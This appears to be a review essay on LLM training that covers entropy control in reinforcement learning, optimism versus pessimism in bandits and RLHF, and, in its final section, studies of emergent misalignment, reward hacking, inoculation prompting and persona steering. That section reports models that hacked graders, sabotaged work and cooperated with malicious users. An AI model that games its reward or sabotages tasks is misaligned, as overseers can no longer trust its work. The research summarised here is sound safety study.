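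Clip-Cov worked well in the agent training run that *What Broke & Why* describes. It kept entropy in a band that declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64, after earlier attempts to control entropy had failed. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH-500 to 0.2% within 400 steps and did not recover. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit. By then almost every answer was wrong, so most updates contained no useful signal and Clip-Cov had almost nothing to act on.

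### Learning only from right answers or only from wrong ones

If pushing up likely tokens in correct answers lowers entropy, a developer can avoid this by training only on wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues compared this with training only on right answers. Both models learned from their own attempts at 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved:

| Test and number of tries | Untrained | GRPO | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
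|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 try | 63.2 | 76.3 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| MATH, 256 tries | 96.9 | 95.5 | 91.2 | 96.9 |
| AIME 2025, 1 try | 6.1 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025, 256 tries | 46.7 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| AMC23, 1 try | 41.0 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 60.9 |
| AMC23, 256 tries | 100 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |

With one try per problem, training on right answers did slightly better on two tests, and training on wrong answers did slightly better on the third. With 256 tries, training on wrong answers did better on all three. That gap was nearly 300 problems on MATH but only three each on AIME and AMC23, which are much smaller tests.

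It may seem strange that a model can learn to solve problems without reinforcing a single correct answer. When training makes one token less likely, however, the probability has to go to others. Suppose the model chose "so" in the earlier example and got the problem wrong. The table compares the push from this update with the push from an entropy bonus:

| Update | "so" (50%) | "thus" (30%) | "hence" (20%) |
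|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer containing "so" | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Entropy bonus | −0.17 | +0.05 | +0.12 |

Penalising a wrong answer raises the probabilities of the alternatives in proportion to their current values, so the model's second choice gains the most. An entropy bonus favours "hence" because it is less likely. Zhu and colleagues object that such a bonus can promote words that make no sense. The bonus gives each of these words only a tiny push, but for a word with a probability of 0.0001 that push is still 16 times the one from penalising the wrong answer, and a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of such words.

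A second experiment counts against the idea that more certainty brings out hidden ability. Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length and solves 94.5% of MATH problems on one try, so Zhu and colleagues knew it had the ability when they trained it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers brought it to 94.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Training on right answers did not improve it and made it significantly worse on MATH. They suggest that this method reinforced the model's usual way of answering, which was not its best.

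When a model was trained only on wrong answers, its performance declined after several hundred updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore added the right answers back at a tenth of their normal weight. The model then trained without the same decline and scored 76.6% on MATH with one try and 96.7% with 256 tries.

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger set of problems and added a second model. The scores are again averages over five mathematics tests, with one try before the slash and 64 after it:

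| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.4 / 68.4 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 42.3 / 67.7 | 42.7 / 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.6 / 54.4 | 21.4 / 57.4 | 21.0 / 58.8 | 17.1 / 57.0 |

On Qwen, as in the earlier results, training on wrong answers worked clearly better when the model had many tries. On Llama, it did worse with one try and slightly worse with 64, even though it left the model with far higher entropy.

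### Does a stronger model need more certainty?

The Llama result fits the idea that learning from wrong answers works only if the model's second choices are good. Zhu and colleagues had suggested that their method might suit models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. Gao and colleagues similarly explain their results by saying that the model's reasoning ability limits what entropy minimisation can add. Both sides therefore say that their rule depends on the model's prior ability, so a developer can't use prior ability to choose between the rules.

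It is also unclear how to measure that ability. In Gao and colleagues' table, Llama-3.1-8B started with a higher average than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet gained 1 point while Qwen gained 22. Another possible measure is how much better a model does with many tries than with one, since a large gap means it can produce good answers but rarely does. In Jin and colleagues' results, that gap was 48 points for untrained Qwen and 40 for Llama. These gaps are too similar to explain why training on wrong answers raised Qwen's one-try score by 22 points and Llama's by less than 3.

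A model's earlier reinforcement learning may matter more than its overall strength. When Gao and colleagues minimised entropy first and then used reinforcement learning, performance kept rising. When they reversed the order, entropy minimisation made the model steadily worse, perhaps because reinforcement learning had already made it about as certain as was useful.

### Does the length of training matter?

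Entropy minimisation improves a model quickly and then starts to harm it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, mathematics scores peaked at around the tenth update and then fell, although entropy kept falling. Jin and colleagues found that with ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and the run in which they kept entropy up eventually overtook it. Both results suggest that extra certainty is more useful in a short training run than in a long one.

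That leaves open which should come first within a run. Gao and colleagues would first make the model more certain, then let it explore. Zhu and colleagues propose the reverse, training on wrong answers as a warm-up for ordinary reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues tried two schedules of the second kind, starting with wrong answers and gradually adding right ones. The one-try averages were 44.9 and 45.1, against 45.0 for GRPO, so the warm-up made almost no difference.

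A third option is to aim for a certain level of entropy. The best version of Jin and colleagues' method gives right answers more weight when entropy is above 0.2 and less when it is below. They compare it to a method from another project, QwenLong-L1.5, which sometimes drops wrong answers instead. The two methods can therefore make opposite changes based on the same idea. Jin and colleagues' version averaged 45.7 on one try, the highest in their comparison, but only 0.7 points above GRPO.

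### Does the measure decide the answer?

The clearest pattern in Jin and colleagues' results is that runs ending with high entropy solved more problems within 64 tries than runs ending with low entropy. In the runs with four updates per batch, final entropy ranged from about 0.015 to 0.88. The five that ended below 0.05 each solved at most 71.3% of the mathematics problems within 64 tries, while the nine that ended above 0.15 each solved at least 72.0%. One-try scores show no such split, ranging from 42.2% to 45.5% in the low-entropy runs and from 42.7% to 45.7% in the others.

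We would expect this if uncertainty helps a model produce different solutions. But other things matter besides entropy, even with many tries. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the ranking of methods changed with model size and with the measure, and did not follow their entropy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH-500 when it always chose the most likely token.

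A method's effect on entropy may also differ from its stated purpose. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, argue that most methods stop improving because they rely too much on what a model already does well. They add an entropy term to each token's advantage to encourage exploration. When Jin and colleagues tried this, the model became more certain, with entropy slightly lower than under plain GRPO, but its one-try score of 45.5 was among the highest. Perhaps rewarding a word chosen at an uncertain point makes the model more certain of that word next time.

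The benefit of higher entropy did not extend beyond mathematics. Jin and colleagues also tested the models on programming and instruction-following, which the training had not covered. Averaged over these two tests, the five low-entropy runs solved 51.4% within 64 tries and the nine high-entropy runs solved 49.5%. The untrained model did better than either group, at 55.3%. On instruction-following, higher entropy correlated with better one-try scores for Qwen (rank correlation 0.63) but worse ones for Llama (−0.83).

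Calibration is a more consistent reason to avoid too much certainty. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen with the entropy coefficient α set to −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. A positive α rewards entropy and a negative α penalizes it, so the experiment tested a bonus and a penalty of equal strength. GRPO made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. The negative α made this worse, and the positive values reduced it. A developer who uses confidence to decide which answers to check would therefore have a reason to prefer the bonus even if it didn't improve accuracy.

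## Should a learning agent be optimistic or pessimistic about what it has not tried?

An entropy bonus encourages a model to try alternatives, whether or not it has tested them before. Other rules depend on how well the agent (the program that chooses actions and receives rewards for them) knows each action. An optimistic agent scores a little-tested action above its average result so far, and a pessimistic agent scores it below. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) write in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that their pessimistic penalty "simply flips the sign" of the bonus that optimistic methods add.

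### An example with two actions

Suppose that action A has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and action B in one of two, so their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write both rules as one formula:

score = average reward + α/√n

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest score. A positive α makes the agent optimistic, and a negative α makes it pessimistic.

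| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, α = 1 | 0.70 | 1.21 | B |
| Neutral, α = 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Pessimistic, α = −1 | 0.50 | −0.21 | A |

A neutral agent and a pessimistic agent would both choose A here. If both tries of B had succeeded, B's average would be 1 and the neutral agent would choose B, but the pessimistic agent would still choose A because B's pessimistic score would be only 0.29.

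### Whether mistakes get corrected

Optimism suits an agent that can keep trying actions and learning from the results. Suppose B really succeeds half the time. The optimistic agent tries B about 24 more times before B's score falls below A's, and loses about 2.4 successes in total. If B really succeeds 80% of the time, the agent learns this and gains 0.2 successes on every later try. A pessimistic agent never learns it, because B's score stays at −0.21 as long as the agent avoids B.

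The best-known optimistic rule, UCB1, uses a bonus that also depends on the total number of tries so far, t. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it as √(3 ln t / 2n). Since ln t keeps growing, an action's bonus slowly rises until the agent tries that action again.

Pessimism suits an agent that must choose from fixed data, such as old medical records, because no new results will correct the mistake if it wrongly picks B. A wrong choice becomes more likely as the number of little-tested actions grows. Suppose the records contain A and 20 other actions, each tried twice and each with a true success rate of 30%. There is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 succeeded both times, in which case a neutral agent would prefer it to A. Jin, Yang and Wang call this a spurious correlation, because the agent chooses the action using the same data that overstated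 its value. With α = −1, the pessimistic agent would stay with A.

### What the theory guarantees

A short argument explains both recommendations. Suppose that each action's true value lies within some distance b of its average, where b is larger for less-tested actions. An optimistic agent chooses the action with the highest upper limit. The best action's true value can't exceed that limit, and the chosen action's true value is at most 2b below it. A pessimistic agent chooses the action with the highest lower limit, which is at least as high as the best action's lower limit. So:

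- the optimist loses at most twice the uncertainty about the action it chooses
- the pessimist loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best action.

The optimist's limit shrinks each time it tries the action again. The pessimist's limit is fixed, but it is already small if the data contain many tries of the best action. With b = 1/√n in the example, the pessimist loses at most 0.2 if A is best. If B is best, the limit is 1.41, which is uninformative because success rates can't differ by more than 1.

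Adding up the optimist's limits over T tries of K actions gives a total loss, called regret, of roughly √(KT). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a bound of this order for upper-confidence-bound methods and notes that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method has a better worst case. Ignoring constants, an agent with ten actions would lose about 316 successes over 10,000 tries, or 3% per try. Over a million tries, the loss would fall to 0.3% per try. When the gaps between actions are fixed, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) reports that UCB1 achieves this rate, which is the best possible up to a constant.

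Jin, Yang and Wang extend the pessimistic guarantee to sequences of decisions. The loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path the best policy would take. If the data cover that path well, this bound halves each time the amount of data quadruples. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that no method can have a much better worst case.

### On fixed data, either sign can be optimal

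Xiao and colleagues proved that this worst-case result is not unique to pessimism. For choices among separate actions, the optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all have nearly the best possible worst case on fixed data, provided that α is not too large in either direction. The worst case depends on the least-tested action, which a pessimist may miss if it is excellent and an optimist may choose if it is terrible.

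They also proved that any rule that does well on some problems does far worse than necessary on others. They illustrated this in simulations with 100 actions, using positive, negative and zero bonuses. Pessimism did best when the data contained many tries of the best or tenth-best action. Optimism did best when the data contained few tries of the best actions and many of the rest, because the agent could rule out the well-tested actions.

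Data of the second kind may be rarer. Suppose five of ten actions, picked at random, have been tested thoroughly and the others once each. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism in at least 251 of 252 cases. With two actions, that minimum falls to half the cases, and in simulations optimism and pessimism each did better in half. As the number of actions grew, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100%. Real records may favour pessimism even more, because they often come from people who were trying to choose well.

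Xiao and colleagues needed another criterion to separate the rules in theory. They divided each rule's loss on a problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the data when the best action is known. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, while the optimistic and neutral rules can do arbitrarily badly. But a large loss counts for less when the data contain little information about the best action, which is when pessimism is likely to miss it. The criterion therefore might not suit someone searching old records for a neglected treatment.

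### Unintended optimism in Q-learning

Some methods are optimistic by accident. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates the value of every action in every situation. It updates each estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimated value among the next available actions. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. Double Q-learning, a common remedy, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, but this tends to make the values too low.

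Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, proposed a method with adjustable bias. It keeps N estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. Their formula gives the average error when eight actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −τ and τ:

| Number of estimates, N | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.40τ |
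| 3 | +0.13τ |
| 4 | −0.06τ |
| 8 | −0.44τ |

They tested the effect of bias on a small problem, averaging over 5,000 runs. The agent could stop with a reward of zero or move on to a choice of eight actions with very noisy rewards. Moving on was right when those rewards averaged 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning learned this fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1, every method learned that stopping was right, and Double Q-learning learned it fastest.

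Overestimation and underestimation each helped in one version of the problem. However, underestimating a good option led to a lasting mistake, while overestimating a bad one only slowed the agent down. The theory predicts this difference for an agent that gathers its own data.

Lan and colleagues also tested seven simple video games, where their method did at least as well as the alternatives. In two of them, Pixelcopter and Asterix, a larger N slowed learning but raised the final score. So some pessimism can help even an agent that gathers its own data, perhaps because ordinary Q-learning is too optimistic. The lowest of N estimates also varies less than a single estimate with the same range of error, so part of the gain may come from lower variance rather than from pessimism.

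### Pessimism about reward models

When a language model learns from a fixed reward model, the new answers it writes during training do not correct the reward model's mistakes, so it is not in the optimist's position. It can learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, just as the agent with old records chose an action that had been lucky twice.

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways of combining their scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models each score one answer 0.7, and score another 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The average favours the second answer, which averages 0.8, but the minimum favours the first. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, where a model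 writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Picking the highest of N noisy scores can lead to the same overestimation as in Q-learning.

### The sign as a setting

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, made the choice between optimism and pessimism an explicit setting in preference learning. Their method, VPO, fits a reward model r by minimising

loss on the preference pairs − sign × α × value of r

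where α is positive and the value of r is the best score that a language model could achieve if r were correct, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The sign is +1 when the developer can collect new preferences during training and −1 when the data are fixed. If two reward models fit the pairs equally well, +1 selects the one that promises more and −1 the one that promises less. This avoids having to estimate uncertainty directly, which is very difficult for large neural networks.

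In practice, VPO adds a term to the DPO loss that pushes the language model away from a selected set of answers when the sign is +1 (optimism) and towards them when it is −1 (pessimism). If these are the preferred answers in the data, pessimism amounts to extra fine-tuning on them.

Cen and colleagues trained three models on fixed data from multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 updates, while pessimistic VPO's held up. The evidence for optimism is weaker. In an experiment that collected new preferences between rounds of training, optimistic VPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, against 20.5% for DPO, but both were at about 22.2% after three rounds. The main language-model experiments tested only pessimism on fixed data and only optimism on newly collected data, so they do not show that the opposite choice would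 have done worse in either setting.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, question whether preference learning needs optimism or pessimism. Developers usually include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength 1/η, the ideal model gives every answer between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. It therefore never completely stops trying any answer that the reference model might give. They prove that the neutral rule is then enough. When new data arrive, its regret grows only as log T over T rounds. On fixed data, the number of examples needed to keep the error below ε grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². In simulations, the neutral rule did about as well as earlier optimistic and pessimistic methods.

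The result is less reassuring when the penalty is weak, because the regret bound is proportional to e^η, and η grows as the penalty weakens. This factor is 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. When gathering new data, the method also draws one of the two answers in every comparison from the reference model, which provides some exploration without a bonus.

### Learning from old answers

Large training runs often update a model on answers written by an older version of it, so the data are neither fully fresh nor fixed. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) argue that OAPL, an existing method that trains on such answers without correcting for their age, works because it is implicitly pessimistic.

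The pessimism that Sakhi and colleagues recommend limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability, however often the model has tried that answer. A standard update formula multiplies an answer's old probability by e^(A/β), where A is the answer's advantage and β sets how strongly the method discourages change. If A is five times β, this formula makes the answer 148 times as likely. A pessimistic target they recommend would make it only 3.7 times as likely.

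Sakhi and colleagues calculate that OAPL, as originally derived, aims for even larger changes than the standard formula. Its designers had made it work by using a larger β to compute advantages than to discourage change. According to Sakhi and colleagues, this adjustment helped because it made the method pessimistic, though they offered this explanation after OAPL had succeeded.

They then tested a version that is pessimistic by design by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Training remained stable with β as low as 0.001 and with answers up to 256 updates old, while training with OAPL became unstable when β was small or the answers were old. But they ran OAPL with a single β, leaving out the adjustment they credit for its success. The experiment supports their account of what is wrong with the original derivation, but it doesn't show that their version beats OAPL as its designers used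 it.

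## Does exposure to bad behaviour in training make a model better or worse behaved?

Developers usually try to keep bad behaviour out of training. They delete abusive text, tell the model not to cheat, and sometimes penalise it for even considering a cheat. Some alignment researchers have done the reverse and report better-behaved models. They have added abusive text to the training data, told the model to be evil, or pushed its internal activity towards an unwanted trait.

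A model can learn about a bad behaviour without showing it, or show it only under some prompts. Opposite rules in alignment are often meant to affect different outcomes, such as what a model learns about a behaviour or when it shows it, so the success of one rule may not be evidence against the other.

### Harmful text in pretraining

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares models pretrained on text filtered for toxicity to different degrees. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that poor recognition could affect behaviour too, because if a model has only a vague concept of toxicity, later training may not be able to suppress toxicity without damaging something else.

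The first experiment used a tiny network with 12 features to represent and only four internal dimensions, so the features had to share directions. When one group of features was rare in the data, its directions overlapped heavily with those of the other features, and the overlap shrank as the team added more examples of that group.

They then pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. The 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic, but it made the toxicity easier to remove. The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10% 4chan text. Steering here means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which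 rises when a treatment harms the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Toxigen test, clean / 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean / 4chan | Loss, clean / 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
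| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

At the same steering strength, the 4chan model was always less toxic, but steering also harmed it more. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one, since their losses are nearly equal (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, because 4chan text reduced toxicity on both tests with almost no extra harm to the model. It helped much less with ordinary fine-tuning, where the Toxigen score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

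The benefit also depends on the steering staying in place. Anyone who can download a model's weights can run it without steering, and the 4chan model is then the more toxic of the two.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses that threat and provides strong evidence for filtering. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on one set of questions about the topic, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

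They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining can usually be undone within several hundred. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled one such safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt.

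O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflict with Li and colleagues by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never saw those documents can't state the facts. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. Filtering should therefore work for facts, while some exposure may help with propensities.

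They offer this as speculation, after seeing both sets of results. For further evidence, they used fine-tuning to attack some smaller models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for toxicity. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. A stronger test would filter out a body of facts and a propensity from the same pretraining data, then attack both in the same way.

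A developer can also keep harmful text and label it. Li and colleagues tested a method from Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), adding a sentence before each training document to state whether the document was toxic, then asking the finished model for a non-toxic post. Toxicity fell to 19.0 on Toxigen, about as low as with strong steering of the clean model, but only to 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Because the label explains the abuse that follows, the model may be less likely to learn abuse as the normal way to write. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea to fine-tuning.

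### Asking for the bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also began to express hostility to humans and misbehave in other ways unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) prevented most of it by adding one line to the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) of every training example: "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When they tested the model without that line, it still wrote insecure code but rarely misbehaved in other ways.

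Their simplest experiment shows how this might work. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" and that line was removed after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, and that request was removed, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

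Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general. For example, suppose the model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish and, independently, a 1% chance of answering in capitals. The loss for an answer with both traits is −log 0.0001, or 9.2, and each trait accounts for half of it. If the prompt raises the probability of Spanish to 95%, the loss drops to 4.7 and capitals account for 99% of it, so nearly all the training now goes towards teaching the model to use capitals.

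This resembles Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives unlikely tokens less weight. But Dynamic Fine-Tuning would have weakened the model's training towards both Spanish and capitals, while a prompt lets the developer choose which of the two the model learns.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) targeted a narrow behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grader instead of doing the task. When they fine-tuned on examples of it, they changed the prompts to request code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the wanted ability. Each team reduced the trait its prompts described. Tan and colleagues' prompts described malice, so the hostility mostly disappeared but the insecure code remained.

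The opposite rule forbids the exploit. Its supporters can argue that a model should practise under the instructions it will later follow, and that permission in training could make cheating a habit. A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025 gave some support to each side. A model that learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning in the company's own coding environments also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the hacking stopped the other misbehaviour, and so did a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable.

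So the choice may depend on whether the developer can enforce a ban. If the grader catches every exploit, the model never learns to hack, and there is no hacking for a prompt to excuse. If the grader still rewards exploits, a prompt that forbids them means the model is also rewarded for disobeying. By the reasoning of Tan and colleagues, the model should then learn to misbehave more generally than it would have with no prompt.

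*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar benefit from permitting hacking in reinforcement learning. Misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Models that hacked under a prompt describing hacking as aligned behaviour scored about the same on misalignment as models that never hacked. The benefit will be smaller where hacking does not lead to wider misalignment. Black and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to hack, but wider misalignment appeared in only some models and runs.

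### Less to learn, or learned for one context?

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour, so the model has less to learn about itself. A rival explanation is that the model learns the bad behaviour fully but associates it with the training prompt. Both predict good behaviour once the prompt is removed, so the ordinary test of inoculation can't distinguish them.

The two explanations differ on which prompts should work. If the prompt is only a marker, a meaningless string should work as well as a description of the trait. Tan and colleagues tried such a string on insecure code, and it did not help. Neither did a placebo prompt that closely matched a successful one but left out the line about errors in the code. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicited a behaviour before training also best prevented the model from learning it. This is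 easy to explain if the prompt supplies a cause for the behaviour, because a prompt that already produces the behaviour leaves little loss for training to reduce.

The most careful test kept the prompt's wording the same and changed what it meant to the model. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, although it had not worked before the model learned that Bob answers in Spanish. If the phrase had acted only as a marker, it would have worked both times. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect, and the team does not explain why.

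Other tests support the rival explanation. If an inoculated model learned nothing general about misbehaviour, it should respond to any new prompt as the original model does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt misbehaved under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues had already seen this, and were surprised that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

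*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports results for a variant of the method. The model first learns an invented word in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Developers then fine-tune the model on risky advice with that word in the system prompts. The table shows misalignment rates under test prompts that left out the invented word but sometimes included an ordinary word with a similar meaning.

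| Cue in the test prompt | Questions like the training data | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave misalignment rates of 0.00 and 0.02. The cues therefore did not cause misbehaviour by themselves, and the fine-tuning must have taught the model something that the cues bring out. After it, a fifth of the answers to familiar kinds of question were misaligned even without a cue.

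It is less obvious why a prompt about secure code should revive misbehaviour learned from insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activity under different prompts, just before it answers. Prompts that revived more of the misbehaviour produced activity closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt, and this similarity was a better predictor of a prompt's effect than similarity in wording. Two prompts with opposite meanings can produce similar activity if both are about code security. However, the model's activity may look similar whenever it is about to misbehave, so the correlation does not prove that the similarity triggers the behaviour.

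*Shallow Beliefs* challenges this explanation more directly. If a prompt works by explaining the hacking away, a model that already believes hacking is acceptable should not need one. The researchers used synthetic documents to train this belief into a model. The model expressed the belief under direct questions, hostile prompts and debate, and it judged its own hacking more favourably, but it still became misaligned. The explanation could still hold if, as the title suggests, the belief was too shallow to affect what the model learned. But the model passed every test of belief the team gave it, so calling the belief shallow may only restate that it failed to protect the model.

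Both explanations may be partly right. A suitable prompt could reduce the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere, while whatever it still learns becomes tied to contexts like the training prompt. Tan and colleagues allow for this, writing that inoculated models might show a trait only when something in the context triggers it. This combined explanation fits the Bob experiment and the revivals, but it would also fit many other results.

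A developer who controls the system prompt may be satisfied with good behaviour in most contexts, but one who releases a model to the public has to expect prompts that nobody tested. *Conditional misalignment* also reports hidden misbehaviour after two ordinary remedies, mixing harmless examples into the data and fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, so this risk isn't a reason to prefer them.

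### Steering towards the unwanted trait

Preventative steering works like inoculation but uses the model's internal activity instead of words. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers average a model's internal activity when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector for that trait. Adding the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

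Preventative steering adds the vector for a trait such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user) during fine-tuning, rather than subtracting it as one might expect, and stops adding it afterwards. According to the textbook, this means the model doesn't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

Suppose a model starts at 0 on the sycophancy direction, and its activity has to reach 4 to match the sycophantic answers in the data. Under this explanation, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 4 units. If the developer adds 3 units by steering during training, the weights need to supply only 1, so the model stays at 1 when the steering stops. If the developer instead subtracts 2 units during training, the weights must supply 6, and the finished model is more sycophantic than it would have been without steering.

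By this reasoning, subtracting the trait during training is a mistake, but subtracting it afterwards is fine. Deleting the trait's direction during training has a different effect. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) removed unwanted concepts from a model's activity as they fine-tuned it. A shift along a deleted direction cannot lower the loss, so training does not push the model towards one. Deleting a trait can therefore keep the weights from learning it, as adding the trait can.

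Preventative steering works less well in real models than in the arithmetic. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests it on Qwen and Llama models. The original models showed the unwanted traits in 4% to 34% of cases, and fine-tuning on data with those traits raised this to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering only partly suppressed the increase, perhaps because it was too weak or because one direction captures only part of a trait. The answers remained coherent at every steering strength.

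The same audit subtracted the vectors from models as they answered. This brought the traits below 6% on every model. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that steering Llama against hallucination cut it to 40%. But these were the original models, which had never trained on the bad data and had much less of each trait to remove. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned models would be a fairer comparison.

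Steering also changed how the models responded to harmful requests, probably because the persona vectors overlap with whatever makes a model refuse. In most cases the models became safer, but steering Llama for sycophancy made it less safe. Each result comes from a single run, so the exceptions could be chance. A developer who adopted the method for one trait would need to retest the model's refusals.

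Adding the steering vector back after training is another way to compare the two explanations. If preventative steering leaves the model less to learn, the vector should affect the steered model about as much as it affects the original. If the model has tied its bad behaviour to the activity the vector adds, the vector should affect the steered model much more.

### Penalising shortcuts in written reasoning

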